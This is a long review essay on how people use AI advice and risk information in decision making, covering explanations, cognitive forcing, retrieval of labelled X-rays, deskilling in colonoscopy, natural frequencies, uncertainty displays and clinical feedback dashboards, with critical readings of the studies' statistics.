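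This check can show that the model's answer is right, but a faulty route doesn't prove it wrong, because another route may exist. Whether the check helps also depends on the question. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person must choose the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that a route to the recommended exit would help little, since the person would still have to find routes to the other two. Showing the shortest route to each exit would let the person compare them.

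A decision maker can't use an explanation to verify most predictions about people. A list of the inputs that raised a patient's risk score shows how the model reached the score, but the patient may still stay well. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so no explanation could show whether the prediction is right.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 experimental tasks. They judged that the explanations let people verify the model's answer in five of these, including mazes and trivia questions. In all five, people using the model did better than either people or the model alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the model's answer and confidence.

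The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were known. Mazes and trivia differ from risk prediction in many other ways. Fok and Weld also use a strict standard of success. If an explanation raised doctors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, but the model alone was right 85% of the time, they would not count the explanation as a success.

Guo and colleagues object that verifiability matters only when an explanation directly reveals the unknown fact, such as whether the patient is ill. An explanation can also help when combined with other things the reader knows. For example, a general statement that the model is often wrong doesn't verify anything about a particular patient, but it may lead a doctor to put more weight on the examination.

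The note about unusual apartments fits this objection, since it helped people correct the model without telling them the right price. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* also fits it. The study asked people without medical training to interpret radiology reports, and when both their first answer and the model's were wrong, seeing the model's explanation moved them towards the right answer.

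Fok and Weld partly accept this. They describe verification as a matter of degree, and they agree that a doctor should worry if a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. The remaining disagreement is about how often people will use such clues, and the clinicians in Jabbour's trial mostly did not. Designers should give people a way to verify the model's answer when they can, but other information may also help if people notice it.

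### Deciding first and slowing down

If seeing a model's answer changes how people look at a case, they might catch more of its mistakes by making their own decision first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 participants to price all twelve apartments before telling them there was a model. Those who then saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. The researchers suggest that people noticed the odd layouts while making their own estimates. However, the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the number of practice apartments. In a dermatology study, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants saw the model's answer before or after making a decision, and found no detectable difference in final accuracy.

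Deciding first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs intended to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recommended a swap and explained it, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

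| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Rating of the system's complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, people were more than three times as accurate if they were forced to think, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. There was no detectable difference between the three designs. Across all the meals, forcing people to think made no difference.

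The figures suggest that this happened because people who had to think more also rejected more good advice. If a quarter of the meals came with wrong advice, accuracy on the other meals must have been about 72% when the advice appeared at once and 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, likewise note that forcing reduces reliance on both right and wrong predictions.

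Whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. In this experiment, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the advice was right. If those figures stayed the same, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the model was wrong more than about 21% of the time. Even if the model was wrong less often than that, a hospital might still want forcing for decisions in which following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

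The trade-off between rejecting wrong advice and following right advice appears in other experiments too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice that was right 75% of the time, displayed in several ways. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and in about two thirds of those trials the advice was right. With one display, people rejected 43.8% of wrong answers but followed only 67.8% of right ones. With another, they rejected 35.4% of wrong answers and followed 77.4% of right ones, and made more correct decisions overall. The difference for right answers was more reliable than the difference for wrong answers, which could be due to chance.

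Forcing also makes systems less satisfying to use. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex. The participants who trusted and liked a system most tended to do worst when its advice was wrong, so a vendor that chose a design by its ratings might choose the one whose users missed the most mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) concludes from earlier research that stricter forcing improves decisions but makes systems less pleasant to use. In the meal experiment, forcing improved decisions only when the AI was wrong.

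A person's first judgement can be useful even if they never see the model's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that software should combine independent judgements from the person and the model. Berger and colleagues say the benefit of combining judgements statistically is well documented. This approach avoids the problem of persuasion, but the professional no longer makes the final decision, which a hospital or court may not accept.

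### Labelled images for comparison

A doctor might check a model's diagnosis by comparing the patient's X-ray with confirmed examples of the disease. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. For each of 12 chest X-rays, the physicians chose from 14 possible answers. They had no help with three of the X-rays. For the other nine, they saw the model's diagnosis either alone, with an optional heat map, or with four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as showing the suggested disease. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right two thirds of the time.

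| Help | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four labelled images | 69% | 27% |

The images may have helped physicians accept right diagnoses, though the five-point difference could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. The study gives no sign that the images helped them catch wrong ones. Solomon and colleagues report overall accuracy of 70% with the images, but that figure covers only the cases the model got right. Over all the cases, accuracy would be about 55%, compared with 52% with the diagnosis alone.

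When the model was wrong, physicians were about as accurate as they were without help, so the researchers suggest that they relied on their own expertise. But these were hard cases that physicians rarely got right even when working alone. As with the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study, steady accuracy doesn't show that they resisted the model's mistakes.

The images were also limited because all four showed the disease the model had suggested. If the model wrongly suggested fluid around the lung, the physician saw four examples of fluid and none of the true disease. One alternative, drawn from Fok and Weld's maze with three exits, is to show examples of each plausible diagnosis side by side. Solomon and colleagues did not test this or measure how long physicians took. Comparing several sets of images would probably slow physicians down.

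### Training and feedback

These experiments contain little direct evidence on whether training helps people catch a model's mistakes. In the apartment study, participants first priced ten practice apartments with the model and saw the true price of each, but they still missed its later mistakes. The practice apartments all had normal layouts, so participants had no chance to learn where the model failed. Training might work better if it focused on the model's known weaknesses. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a simulated control task.

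Feedback means telling people the right answer after they decide, so they can learn when to trust the model and when to trust themselves. Berger and colleagues recoded the 74 studies from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only ten gave such feedback. They compared people using a model with whichever did better alone, the person or the model. The table shows the standardised differences with 95% intervals, and a positive number means people using the model did better.

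| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Where people also saw explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Studies with and without feedback differed by 0.60 (0 to 0.94) when people were given explanations, but showed no clear difference when they weren't. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback which ones to believe.

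This is plausible, but only 24 of the 370 effects came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and those 24 came from just four studies. One was the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which matched the model's accuracy to people's, and this made it easier for the two together to do better than either alone. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of Vaccaro and colleagues' other study characteristics included, and the effects kept the same direction, but none of the studies had assigned feedback at random.

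Feedback is also harder to provide on a ward than in a laboratory. Almost all the experiments that gave feedback gave it after every case, but a doctor who sends a patient home may learn weeks later that the diagnosis was wrong, or never learn it. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback. To give feedback, a hospital would have to collect the outcomes and show them to the doctors who made the decisions.

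### What people keep when the display is gone

A display can improve people's decisions while it is shown but teach them nothing. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) measured the two effects separately by asking online participants which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each fact, for example that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested whether they had learned it.

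In an experiment with 251 people, participants who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions, but they learned no more than people who were only told whether their answers were right. Asking another 268 people to answer before they saw the advice also improved their decisions without teaching them. In a third experiment, 221 people saw the explanation without the recommendation, and they both made better decisions and learned. A repeat with 300 people found the same result.

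Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people had to think about the explanation when it was their only help, but could skip it when they also got a recommendation. The simulated AI's advice was always right, so the experiments don't show whether people who learned more would also catch more mistakes. Participants also answered all the questions in one session, and the explanations stated general facts about food that they could apply to the next meal. A doctor might learn much less from a list of SHAP values for one patient.

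People can also learn to make the model's mistakes themselves. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes an experiment in which trainees who had received AI advice repeated the AI's systematic bias in later decisions made without the advice. They were slightly more accurate on the kinds of case the AI had got right. According to the paper, they may have become more inclined to give certain answers rather than better at judging the cases.

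Long use of a model might even weaken the skill doctors need to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (a difference of 6.0 points, 95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

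The study did not randomize doctors or patients, so the fall could reflect a change in the patients or the season. A later trial in Norway found no such fall (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using detection software, and recorded how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

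| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. The 36.3% detection rate afterwards mostly reflects who performed the procedures, not lasting improvement. Three doctors with below-average detection rates did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in that phase were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34).

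The trial doesn't rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the change in Poland. Even the less experienced doctors in Norway had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Neither study included doctors who had learned the procedure with the software and never worked without it.

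## How should risks and uncertainty be shown?

Even when a model is right, people can draw the wrong conclusion because of how its output is presented. Suppose 2% of a hospital's ward patients are about to deteriorate. An alert flags 80% of these patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other patients unflagged (its specificity). A doctor who knows these figures and sees a flagged patient may well wrongly think the patient's risk of deteriorating is about 80%.

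The same facts can be given as counts. Of 1,000 patients, 20 will deteriorate, and the alert flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 who will stay stable. So 16 of the 114 flagged patients will deteriorate, which means a flagged patient's risk is 14%.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. A reader given the percentages has to use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and compute (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1). A reader given the counts only has to compute 16 / (16 + 98). Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, explain that this is simpler because the counts already reflect how common the event is.

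Suppose a doctor would call the intensive care team when a patient's risk reaches 30%. The doctor would call for every flagged patient if they thought the alert meant an 80% risk, but wouldn't call for any based on the alert alone if they thought it meant a 14% risk.

### Doctors, percentages and counts

In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer compared percentages with natural frequencies in a study of 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf. For each of four medical tests, the physicians estimated how likely a patient with a positive result was to have the disease. One was a stool test for colon cancer, for which the right answer was about 5%. Only one of the 24 physicians who saw percentages for this test came close, and the group's answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Of the 24 who saw natural frequencies, 16 were right.

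Later experiments found smaller gains. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 681 medical students and doctors to one of the two forms and asked how likely infection was after a positive COVID-19 test. The right answer was 26%, but more than a third of participants said about 90%, the test's sensitivity. Participants' median confidence was 80 out of 100. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports a similar comparison outside medicine.

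| Participants | Right with percentages | Right with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 48 physicians, four tests | 10% | 46% |
| 681 medical students and doctors, one test | 9% | 21% |
| Managers, four tasks | 20% | 39% |

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, pooled 90 effects from 30 papers and confirmed the benefit of natural frequencies over percentages. The benefit was smaller when both formats came with a picture. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that in the published meta-analysis, an average of 4% of people solved the problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies.

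Natural frequencies help, but most people still get the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many participants converted the counts back into percentages and then went wrong in a calculation they could have avoided. A diagram may prevent some of these errors. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% of answers were right when the counts were in a text, and 60% were right when they were in a tree that split the group step by step. With percentages, the figures were 6% for text and 22% for a tree.

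Medical training doesn't seem to prevent mistakes in reasoning with percentages. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians eight diagnostic problems in percentages. Depending on the problem, 57% to 93% of the physicians answered incorrectly, and they did not score detectably better than a group of psychology and medical students.

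Training in this skill works better, at least in the short term. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, taught 577 medical students for an hour to convert percentages into counts. The share who solved a problem rose from 36% to 64% when it was given in percentages, and from 68% to 89% when it was given in natural frequencies. The students took the second test immediately after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how long the skill lasts. The two problems were also about different things, poisonous mushrooms and members of a choir, so one may have been easier.

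People may not notice which format helps them. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost 30% of people interpreted the results correctly when they saw counts and almost nobody did when they saw percentages, but people rated the two formats about equally useful.

Software can spare doctors this calculation by printing "14%" beside the patient's name, which works well for a single prediction. But the figure is right only where 2% of patients deteriorate. Among 1,000 patients on a ward where 10% do, the same alert would flag 80 of the 100 who deteriorate and 90 of the other 900, so 47% of flagged patients would deteriorate. Doctors who know only the printed 14% can't adjust for this difference; they need to understand the counts behind it.

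The argument for natural frequencies is that they reduce the calculation readers have to do, so it doesn't support merely printing "14 in 100" instead of "14%". *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) uses this distinction to explain why two publications from 2011 seemed to contradict each other. One found that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. The other found no such advantage, but it had compared statements such as "2% had diarrhoea" with "20 in every 1,000 had diarrhoea", neither of which requires any calculation.

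Natural frequencies also lose their advantage when the calculation gets longer. Suppose a flagged patient then tests positive on a blood test that is as accurate as the alert and independent of it. The doctor has to take 80% of 16 and 10% of 98, which gives 12.8 and 9.8, and then divide 12.8 by their sum to get a risk of 57%. Odds make this easier. The patient's odds of deteriorating start at 20 to 980. Each positive result multiplies the first number by 8, because it is eight times as common among patients who will deteriorate (80%) as among those who won't (10%). The odds become 160 to 980 after the alert and 1,280 to 980 after the blood test.

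Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, compared natural frequencies with odds among 329 medical and psychology students. For one test, 36.2% were right with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds. For two tests in a row, 4.9% were right with natural frequencies and 10.6% with odds. The students found odds harder to understand, and they judged the same test to be more accurate when it was described in odds.

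### Intervals, dots and bus times

A forecast can also show how uncertain it is. An interval gives a range, such as 8 to 15 minutes until the next bus, and states the chance that the actual wait will fall within it. A dot plot shows equally likely outcomes as dots that people can count. If 3 of 20 dots lie before the 8-minute mark, the bus has a 15% chance of coming before then.

Fernandes and colleagues (2018) asked people to use such displays to decide when to arrive at a bus stop. Wu and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment. In one version, participants earned 8 coins for each minute they spent elsewhere before going to the stop and lost 14 for each minute they waited there. Arriving a minute later was therefore worth 22 coins to someone who still caught the bus. Someone who missed it had to wait about another half hour and lost about 420 coins. The best plan was to arrive well before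 the bus was expected, and how early depended on how uncertain its arrival time was.

Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the two best displays were a plot with 50 dots and a curve showing the chance that the bus would have come by each minute. With the dots, half of people's decisions earned more than 95% of the best possible payoff, and about 80% earned more than 90%.

Wu and colleagues calculated that a participant who ignored the forecasts and arrived at the same, well-chosen time in every trial would have earned 92%, 90% or 96% of the best payoff, depending on the version. Using every forecast perfectly would have added only 69 to 93 coins per decision, on payoffs of roughly 850 to 1,900. Over 40 decisions, that gain was worth about 4 to 28 cents, so participants had little reason to study the displays.

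People captured some of this value. Their average payoffs were higher than those of the fixed choice in two versions, and in the third, only people who saw intervals averaged less than the fixed choice. To find out why they did not earn more, Wu and colleagues gave people's choices to an ideal reasoner, which can correct for habits such as always arriving three minutes too late. By this measure, the choices reflected more than 80% of the available information in one version and more than 60% in the other two, except in one group that saw no uncertainty, where the figure was 47%. Most of the loss came from poor choices by people who had understood much of the forecast. People who saw intervals had the most trouble turning what they knew into a good choice.

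The reanalysis also changed the ranking of displays. Short texts that gave the chance of the bus arriving after a certain time came first, while the 50-dot plot came fourth in two versions and eighth in the third. Wu and colleagues averaged over all the trials, whereas the original ranking used only the last one. They also couldn't reproduce the original payoffs exactly. Their figures differed by as much as 100 coins, which is more than the value of the information. Neither ranking is therefore a safe basis for choosing a display. The figures for the fixed choice don't require a model of how people behaved, but they depend on the same payoff calculation.

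A second experiment suggests that reading a probability from a chart is a different skill from acting on it. Kale and colleagues (2021) showed participants the likely scores of a fantasy sports team with and without a new player. Participants decided whether to pay for the player and estimated the chance that the team would score higher with the player. According to Wu and colleagues, participants' decisions earned fairly close to the ideal amount, and more than they would have earned by acting on their own estimates. Testing only how well participants estimated the probability would have understated how well they could use the charts.

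In that experiment, people's estimates reflected the most information with dot plots and the least with animations that showed one possible outcome after another. Wu and colleagues suggest that people stopped watching the animations too soon. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary based on a systematic review of health studies with lay adults, finds too little evidence to recommend animation.

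### When a model states its confidence

Suppose a poorly calibrated model assigns 95% confidence to its diagnosis for each of 100 X-rays but gets only 75 right, while a doctor working alone would get 85 right. A doctor who believes the 95% figure will follow the model every time and get 75 right. If the screen showed 75%, the doctor would have good reason to rely on their own reading instead.

The ideal reasoner in Wu and colleagues' method wouldn't make this mistake, because it knows how often each display goes with each outcome. It would treat "95%" as a label for cases in which the model is right 75% of the time. For the same reason, the method counts the bus display without uncertainty as fully informative, since each forecast had a different average time from which an ideal reasoner could work out the rest. People can't do this, so a hospital has to check the model's figures against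 its own past cases and correct them before staff see them.

There is little evidence on how clinicians use these figures. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two examined the effect of showing how certain the model was. In one, by Knoery and colleagues (2019), clinicians diagnosed heart attacks from electrocardiograms. They did better when they saw how certain the model was, but their performance fell when it was highly certain.

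Jackson and colleagues suggest automation bias as a possible reason. If they are right, the harm must have come from wrong answers shown with high certainty, because following a right answer can't make a decision worse. A well-calibrated model should rarely give such answers. When an experiment contains many of them, participants who trust the stated certainty are responding reasonably to bad information, and better calibration would help them more than a warning to be sceptical. The other study was the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, which used boxes and examples.

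### Stating a risk or telling people what to do

If people understand a forecast but choose badly, a designer could tell them what to do instead of showing the probability. Jackson and colleagues report that, in a 2022 study by Adam and colleagues, instructions made people agree with a model more than neutral information did. Adam and colleagues were looking for ways to limit the harm from biased models in emergencies, and agreeing more with a biased model can be a drawback. In a 2025 study of breast imaging by Calisto and colleagues, assertive advice improved some measures of clinicians' attitudes to the model. Neither result shows that instructions lead to better decisions.

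An instruction also contains someone's judgement about when a risk is worth acting on. In the earlier parking lot example from Wu and colleagues, loosely based on Savelli and Joslyn (2013), salting was worthwhile above roughly a 10% chance of frost. Only the two riskier kinds of night exceeded that threshold, at 10.6% and 15.9%. For the owner of that parking lot, the message "salt tonight" on those nights is as good as the probability and easier to use. But an owner who pays more for salting, and should salt only above 12%, would waste salt on the 10.6% nights by following the same message. The probability would work for both owners, provided that each knew their own threshold.

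On a hospital ward, the right threshold can vary from patient to patient. The message "call the intensive care team" may suit most people with a 14% risk but not someone who has refused intensive care. An instruction may also make a problem with the model harder to notice, because a doctor can compare "14%" with the patient's condition but cannot tell from an instruction whether the case was clear or borderline. Instructions are therefore easier to justify where everyone agrees on the threshold and the model is reliable. Where either is in doubt, a display could show both the risk and the level at which the hospital recommends a call, so that a doctor could see the reason for the advice and decide whether to follow it.

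### Why no format is best for everything

Vessey proposed the theory of cognitive fit to explain conflicting experiments on graphs and tables, and it may also explain these mixed results. In this theory, people can work directly from a display that suits their task, but otherwise they have to convert the information first, which takes time and causes mistakes.

The theory fits much of the evidence on risk. Counts suit a question about one test because the reader can use them without conversion. With two tests, the reader has to turn some of the counts back into rates, so odds work better. The reader's habits matter too. In the experiment by Schulz and colleagues, students who had seen similar problems before did particularly well with natural frequencies, but they did worse with odds than students who had not seen such problems.

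The theory's weakness is that researchers can say whichever display worked best fitted the task, unless they specify beforehand what the task requires. Schulz and colleagues did predict that odds would be better for two tests, but they based this on the number of calculations each form required. The theory also does little to predict how large the benefit will be. Even with odds, nine in ten students got the answer for two tests wrong.

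The three versions of the bus experiment used the same displays and the same kind of decision, and differed only in their payoffs. In Wu and colleagues' reanalysis, the group that saw one of the short texts was the best at turning what they knew into a good choice in two versions, but only sixth best in the third. If that change is real, matching a display to the type of task isn't enough, and designers would also have to test it with the payoffs its users face.

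## Do dashboards change what professionals do?

Most experiments described so far gave people one case at a time, away from their usual work. Researchers have tested dashboards mainly in working clinics, sometimes with thousands of doctors, and measured what the doctors then prescribed or ordered.

Some dashboards list current patients who may need a decision, such as people who qualify for a cholesterol drug but don't take one. Others show professionals their own past performance, such as how often they gave antibiotics for a cold. Most trials have tested performance dashboards. These are a form of audit and feedback, in which someone measures professionals' work against a standard and tells them the result. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, distinguish audit and feedback from decision support, which prompts a choice about one patient during a visit. They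 think professionals absorb feedback best when they aren't with a patient.

Both kinds of dashboard can contain model output. A patient list may include a risk score, and a performance report may compare how much a doctor prescribed with the amount a model predicted for the doctor's patients. But most feedback in the trials consisted of plain measurements, such as prescription counts.

These trials are still relevant to model output, because a doctor has to open the dashboard, believe it and find time to act on it whether it shows a count or a prediction. But we can learn little from them about what happens when a model is wrong, because the dashboards showed counts of past prescriptions rather than predictions.

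### The average effect of feedback

The largest review of feedback trials is *Audit and feedback* by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. This edition first appeared in 2025 and was reissued in June 2026. It covers 292 randomised trials up to June 2020. In 177 of them, researchers used yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient received the recommended drug, to compare groups with and without feedback. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, but the weighted mean was 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2).

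The mean and median differ mainly because a few large gains raise the mean but not the median. If five trials found gains of 0, 1, 3, 8 and 20 points, the median would be 3 and the mean 6.4. The review's mean also gives more weight to larger trials and accounts for some trials reporting several outcomes. A clinic planning a single feedback scheme should expect a gain nearer the median, but results vary widely. About a quarter of the outcomes improved by more than 8.6 points, and about a quarter did not improve at all.

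Ivers and Foy report that effects have grown slightly over the past decade, but the review's headline median has fallen from 4.3 points in the 2012 edition. Comparing that earlier median with the new mean of 6.2 would be a mistake.

Feedback had larger effects where performance started low and where researchers added other help, such as training. After allowing for both, Cochrane found larger effects when feedback

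- covered the individual and not the whole team
- compared people with top performers or a benchmark
- involved a local colleague whom the recipient already knew
- allowed discussion, instead of arriving only in writing
- came with an action plan, or with someone to help people use the feedback.

The number of measures in the report made no detectable difference, and neither did comparing professionals with the average of all their peers or having them help write the action plan.

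Repeated feedback was unexpectedly linked to smaller effects. Ivers and Foy describe a theory in which people act when they see a gap between their performance and a target, and a busy doctor can easily put aside a single report. The 2012 edition had also found larger effects when people received feedback more than once, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*.

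The new result may have little to do with repetition, because it comes from comparing different trials, and researchers may plan monthly reports for habits that are hard to change and a single letter for easier ones. A single letter can work. The NHS's *Effect of Antibiotic-Prescribing Feedback to High-Volume Primary Care Physicians* summarises a Canadian trial in which one mailed letter about the length of treatment reduced antibiotic prescribing by 5% among doctors who prescribed a lot. That trial doesn't show whether a second letter would have helped.

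The same caution applies to the action plans and the familiar colleagues, because trials with those features may have differed in other ways. Trials that randomly assigned different forms of feedback provide stronger evidence. Their results favour comparing people with their peers over giving no comparison, and making the most important problems easy to find and act on.

### Swiss doctors and Scottish dentists

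*Effectiveness of clinical dashboards as audit and feedback or clinical decision support* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 11 randomised trials of dashboards meant to change drug use or test ordering. The two largest trials tested performance feedback on antibiotic use and had different results.

A Swiss trial included 2,900 primary care physicians. Every quarter, half of them received a one-page bar chart of their antibiotic prescriptions per 100 consultations, next to an adjusted average for their peers. In the second year, the physicians who received the chart prescribed 1.7% less than the other half, but the interval ran from 5.1% less to 1.7% more. In Scotland, some dentists received a line graph of their own monthly prescribing. Over a year, they prescribed 5.7% fewer antibiotics per 100 treatment claims than dentists without the graph (interval 1.1% to 10.2% fewer).

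Xie and colleagues report two explanations from the Swiss researchers for the lack of effect, that Switzerland already had the lowest antibiotic use in Europe and that the data behind the charts were incomplete. They also point out that the feedback to Scottish dentists included what to do and how it would affect patients' health. A low starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because a later Swiss trial that chose doctors with higher prescribing rates also found no effect (included in McCarthy, Moynagh and colleagues, 2025, *Effectiveness of interactive dashboards to optimize prescribing in general practice*). Forgotten passwords can't explain the first Swiss result, because the charts came by post.

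The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. A true reduction of 3% would be consistent with both trials.

### Dashboards that contain predictions

In *Effect of an Automated Patient Dashboard Using Active Choice and Peer Comparison*, Patel, Kurtzman and colleagues (2018) tested a patient list that included a risk score. They randomly assigned 96 primary care physicians at the University of Pennsylvania to three groups. Two groups received an email linking to a list of their patients who qualified for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but had never been prescribed one. The list gave each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, cholesterol levels and other information. Physicians could prescribe for everyone with one click or decide patient by patient, and had to give a reason for each refusal. In one of these two groups, the email also told most physicians how their past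 prescribing compared with that of better-performing colleagues.

| | Usual care | Patient list | List and peer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who opened the list | | 16 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Physicians who submitted prescriptions through it | | 4 | 8 |
| Physicians who signed the resulting orders | | 2 | 8 |
| Patients prescribed a statin within two months | 2.6% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Adjusted difference from usual care, in percentage points (95% interval) | | 4.1 (−0.8 to 13.1) | 5.8 (0.9 to 13.5) |

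Patel and colleagues conclude that the peer comparison made physicians engage more with the list. But fewer of the physicians who received the comparison opened the list, and the groups were so small that even the difference between eight and two signatures could be due to chance. The effects of 4.1 and 5.8 points are also too close together and too uncertain to show that the comparison added anything.

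Two physicians may account for most of the increase in statin prescriptions in the list-only group. They were the only ones in that group who signed orders from the list, and 116 patients received a statin, compared with about 45 expected at the usual-care rate. The trial also counted every new prescription as a success, so a doctor who prescribed for everyone with one click would have scored better than one who read the whole list and decided against prescribing for some patients for good reasons. Because the usual-care group had no list, the trial can't separate the effect of the risk score from the effect of having a list.

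A dashboard can also change what clinicians discuss with patients without changing the treatment. In *Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity in the Clinical Care* (2025), a randomised trial in mental health care, clinicians with a dashboard discussed patients' digital social activity 1.07 times on average, compared with 0.18 times in usual care. They did not make more adjustments to patients' care than clinicians in the usual-care group.

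Performance reports use predictions to make comparisons fairer, since a hospital doctor who orders many strong antibiotics may simply have sicker patients. Witt, Prakash-Asrani and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Peer Comparison Feedback and Hospitalist Antibiotic Prescribing*, studied reports that divided the antibiotic days each doctor ordered by the number a model predicted, so a ratio of 1.2 meant 20% more than predicted. The 169 doctors also attended one training session. Their prescribing was 3% lower with the reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance (rate ratio 0.97, interval 0.91 to 1.04). The adjustment covered sepsis, end-stage kidney disease and urinary infections, as Cluck describes in *You’ve Got Mail*. A doctor whose patients were sicker in some other way could still have had good reason to reject the ratio.

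### Why the reviews read differently

*Impact of visualising healthcare quality performance* (Yang, Alveyn and colleagues, 2024) gives a more hopeful account. Ten of the 12 studies it reviewed reported a significant change in at least one measure. But only two of the 12 assigned the dashboard at random, and a study with several measures has several chances of finding a change. Yang and colleagues also warn that researchers may not publish unsuccessful results.

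Without random assignment, researchers can credit a dashboard with an improvement that was already under way. In a British study of unnecessary aspirin, prescribing had improved before the dashboard went live, so McCarthy and colleagues did not count the study as a success. *Effectiveness of interactive dashboards as audit and feedback tools in primary care* (Meier, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) lists the same result as a fall of more than half in the odds of inappropriate prescribing.

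Comparing people who open a dashboard with people who don't is just as risky. In a US trial of 573 clinicians, Linder and colleagues gave some of them a dashboard of their antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections, and found no difference between the groups with and without it. Among clinicians who had the dashboard, those who opened it prescribed antibiotics at 42% of these visits and the rest at 50%. Clinicians who were already careful about prescribing may have been more likely to open it. Xie and colleagues make the gap look like stronger evidence than it is, because their table presents two comparisons of users and non-users as comparisons of the randomised groups.

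It is also hard to separate a dashboard's effect from that of the support that comes with it. McCarthy and colleagues found effects in six of seven studies that combined a dashboard with training, prompts or similar support, but in only one of six that tested a dashboard alone. One Scottish scheme in Meier and colleagues' review cut the odds of high-risk prescribing by 37%, and hospital admissions for gastrointestinal bleeding fell by about a third. The practices also received financial incentives and visits from a pharmacist, so these results can't show how much the dashboard contributed.

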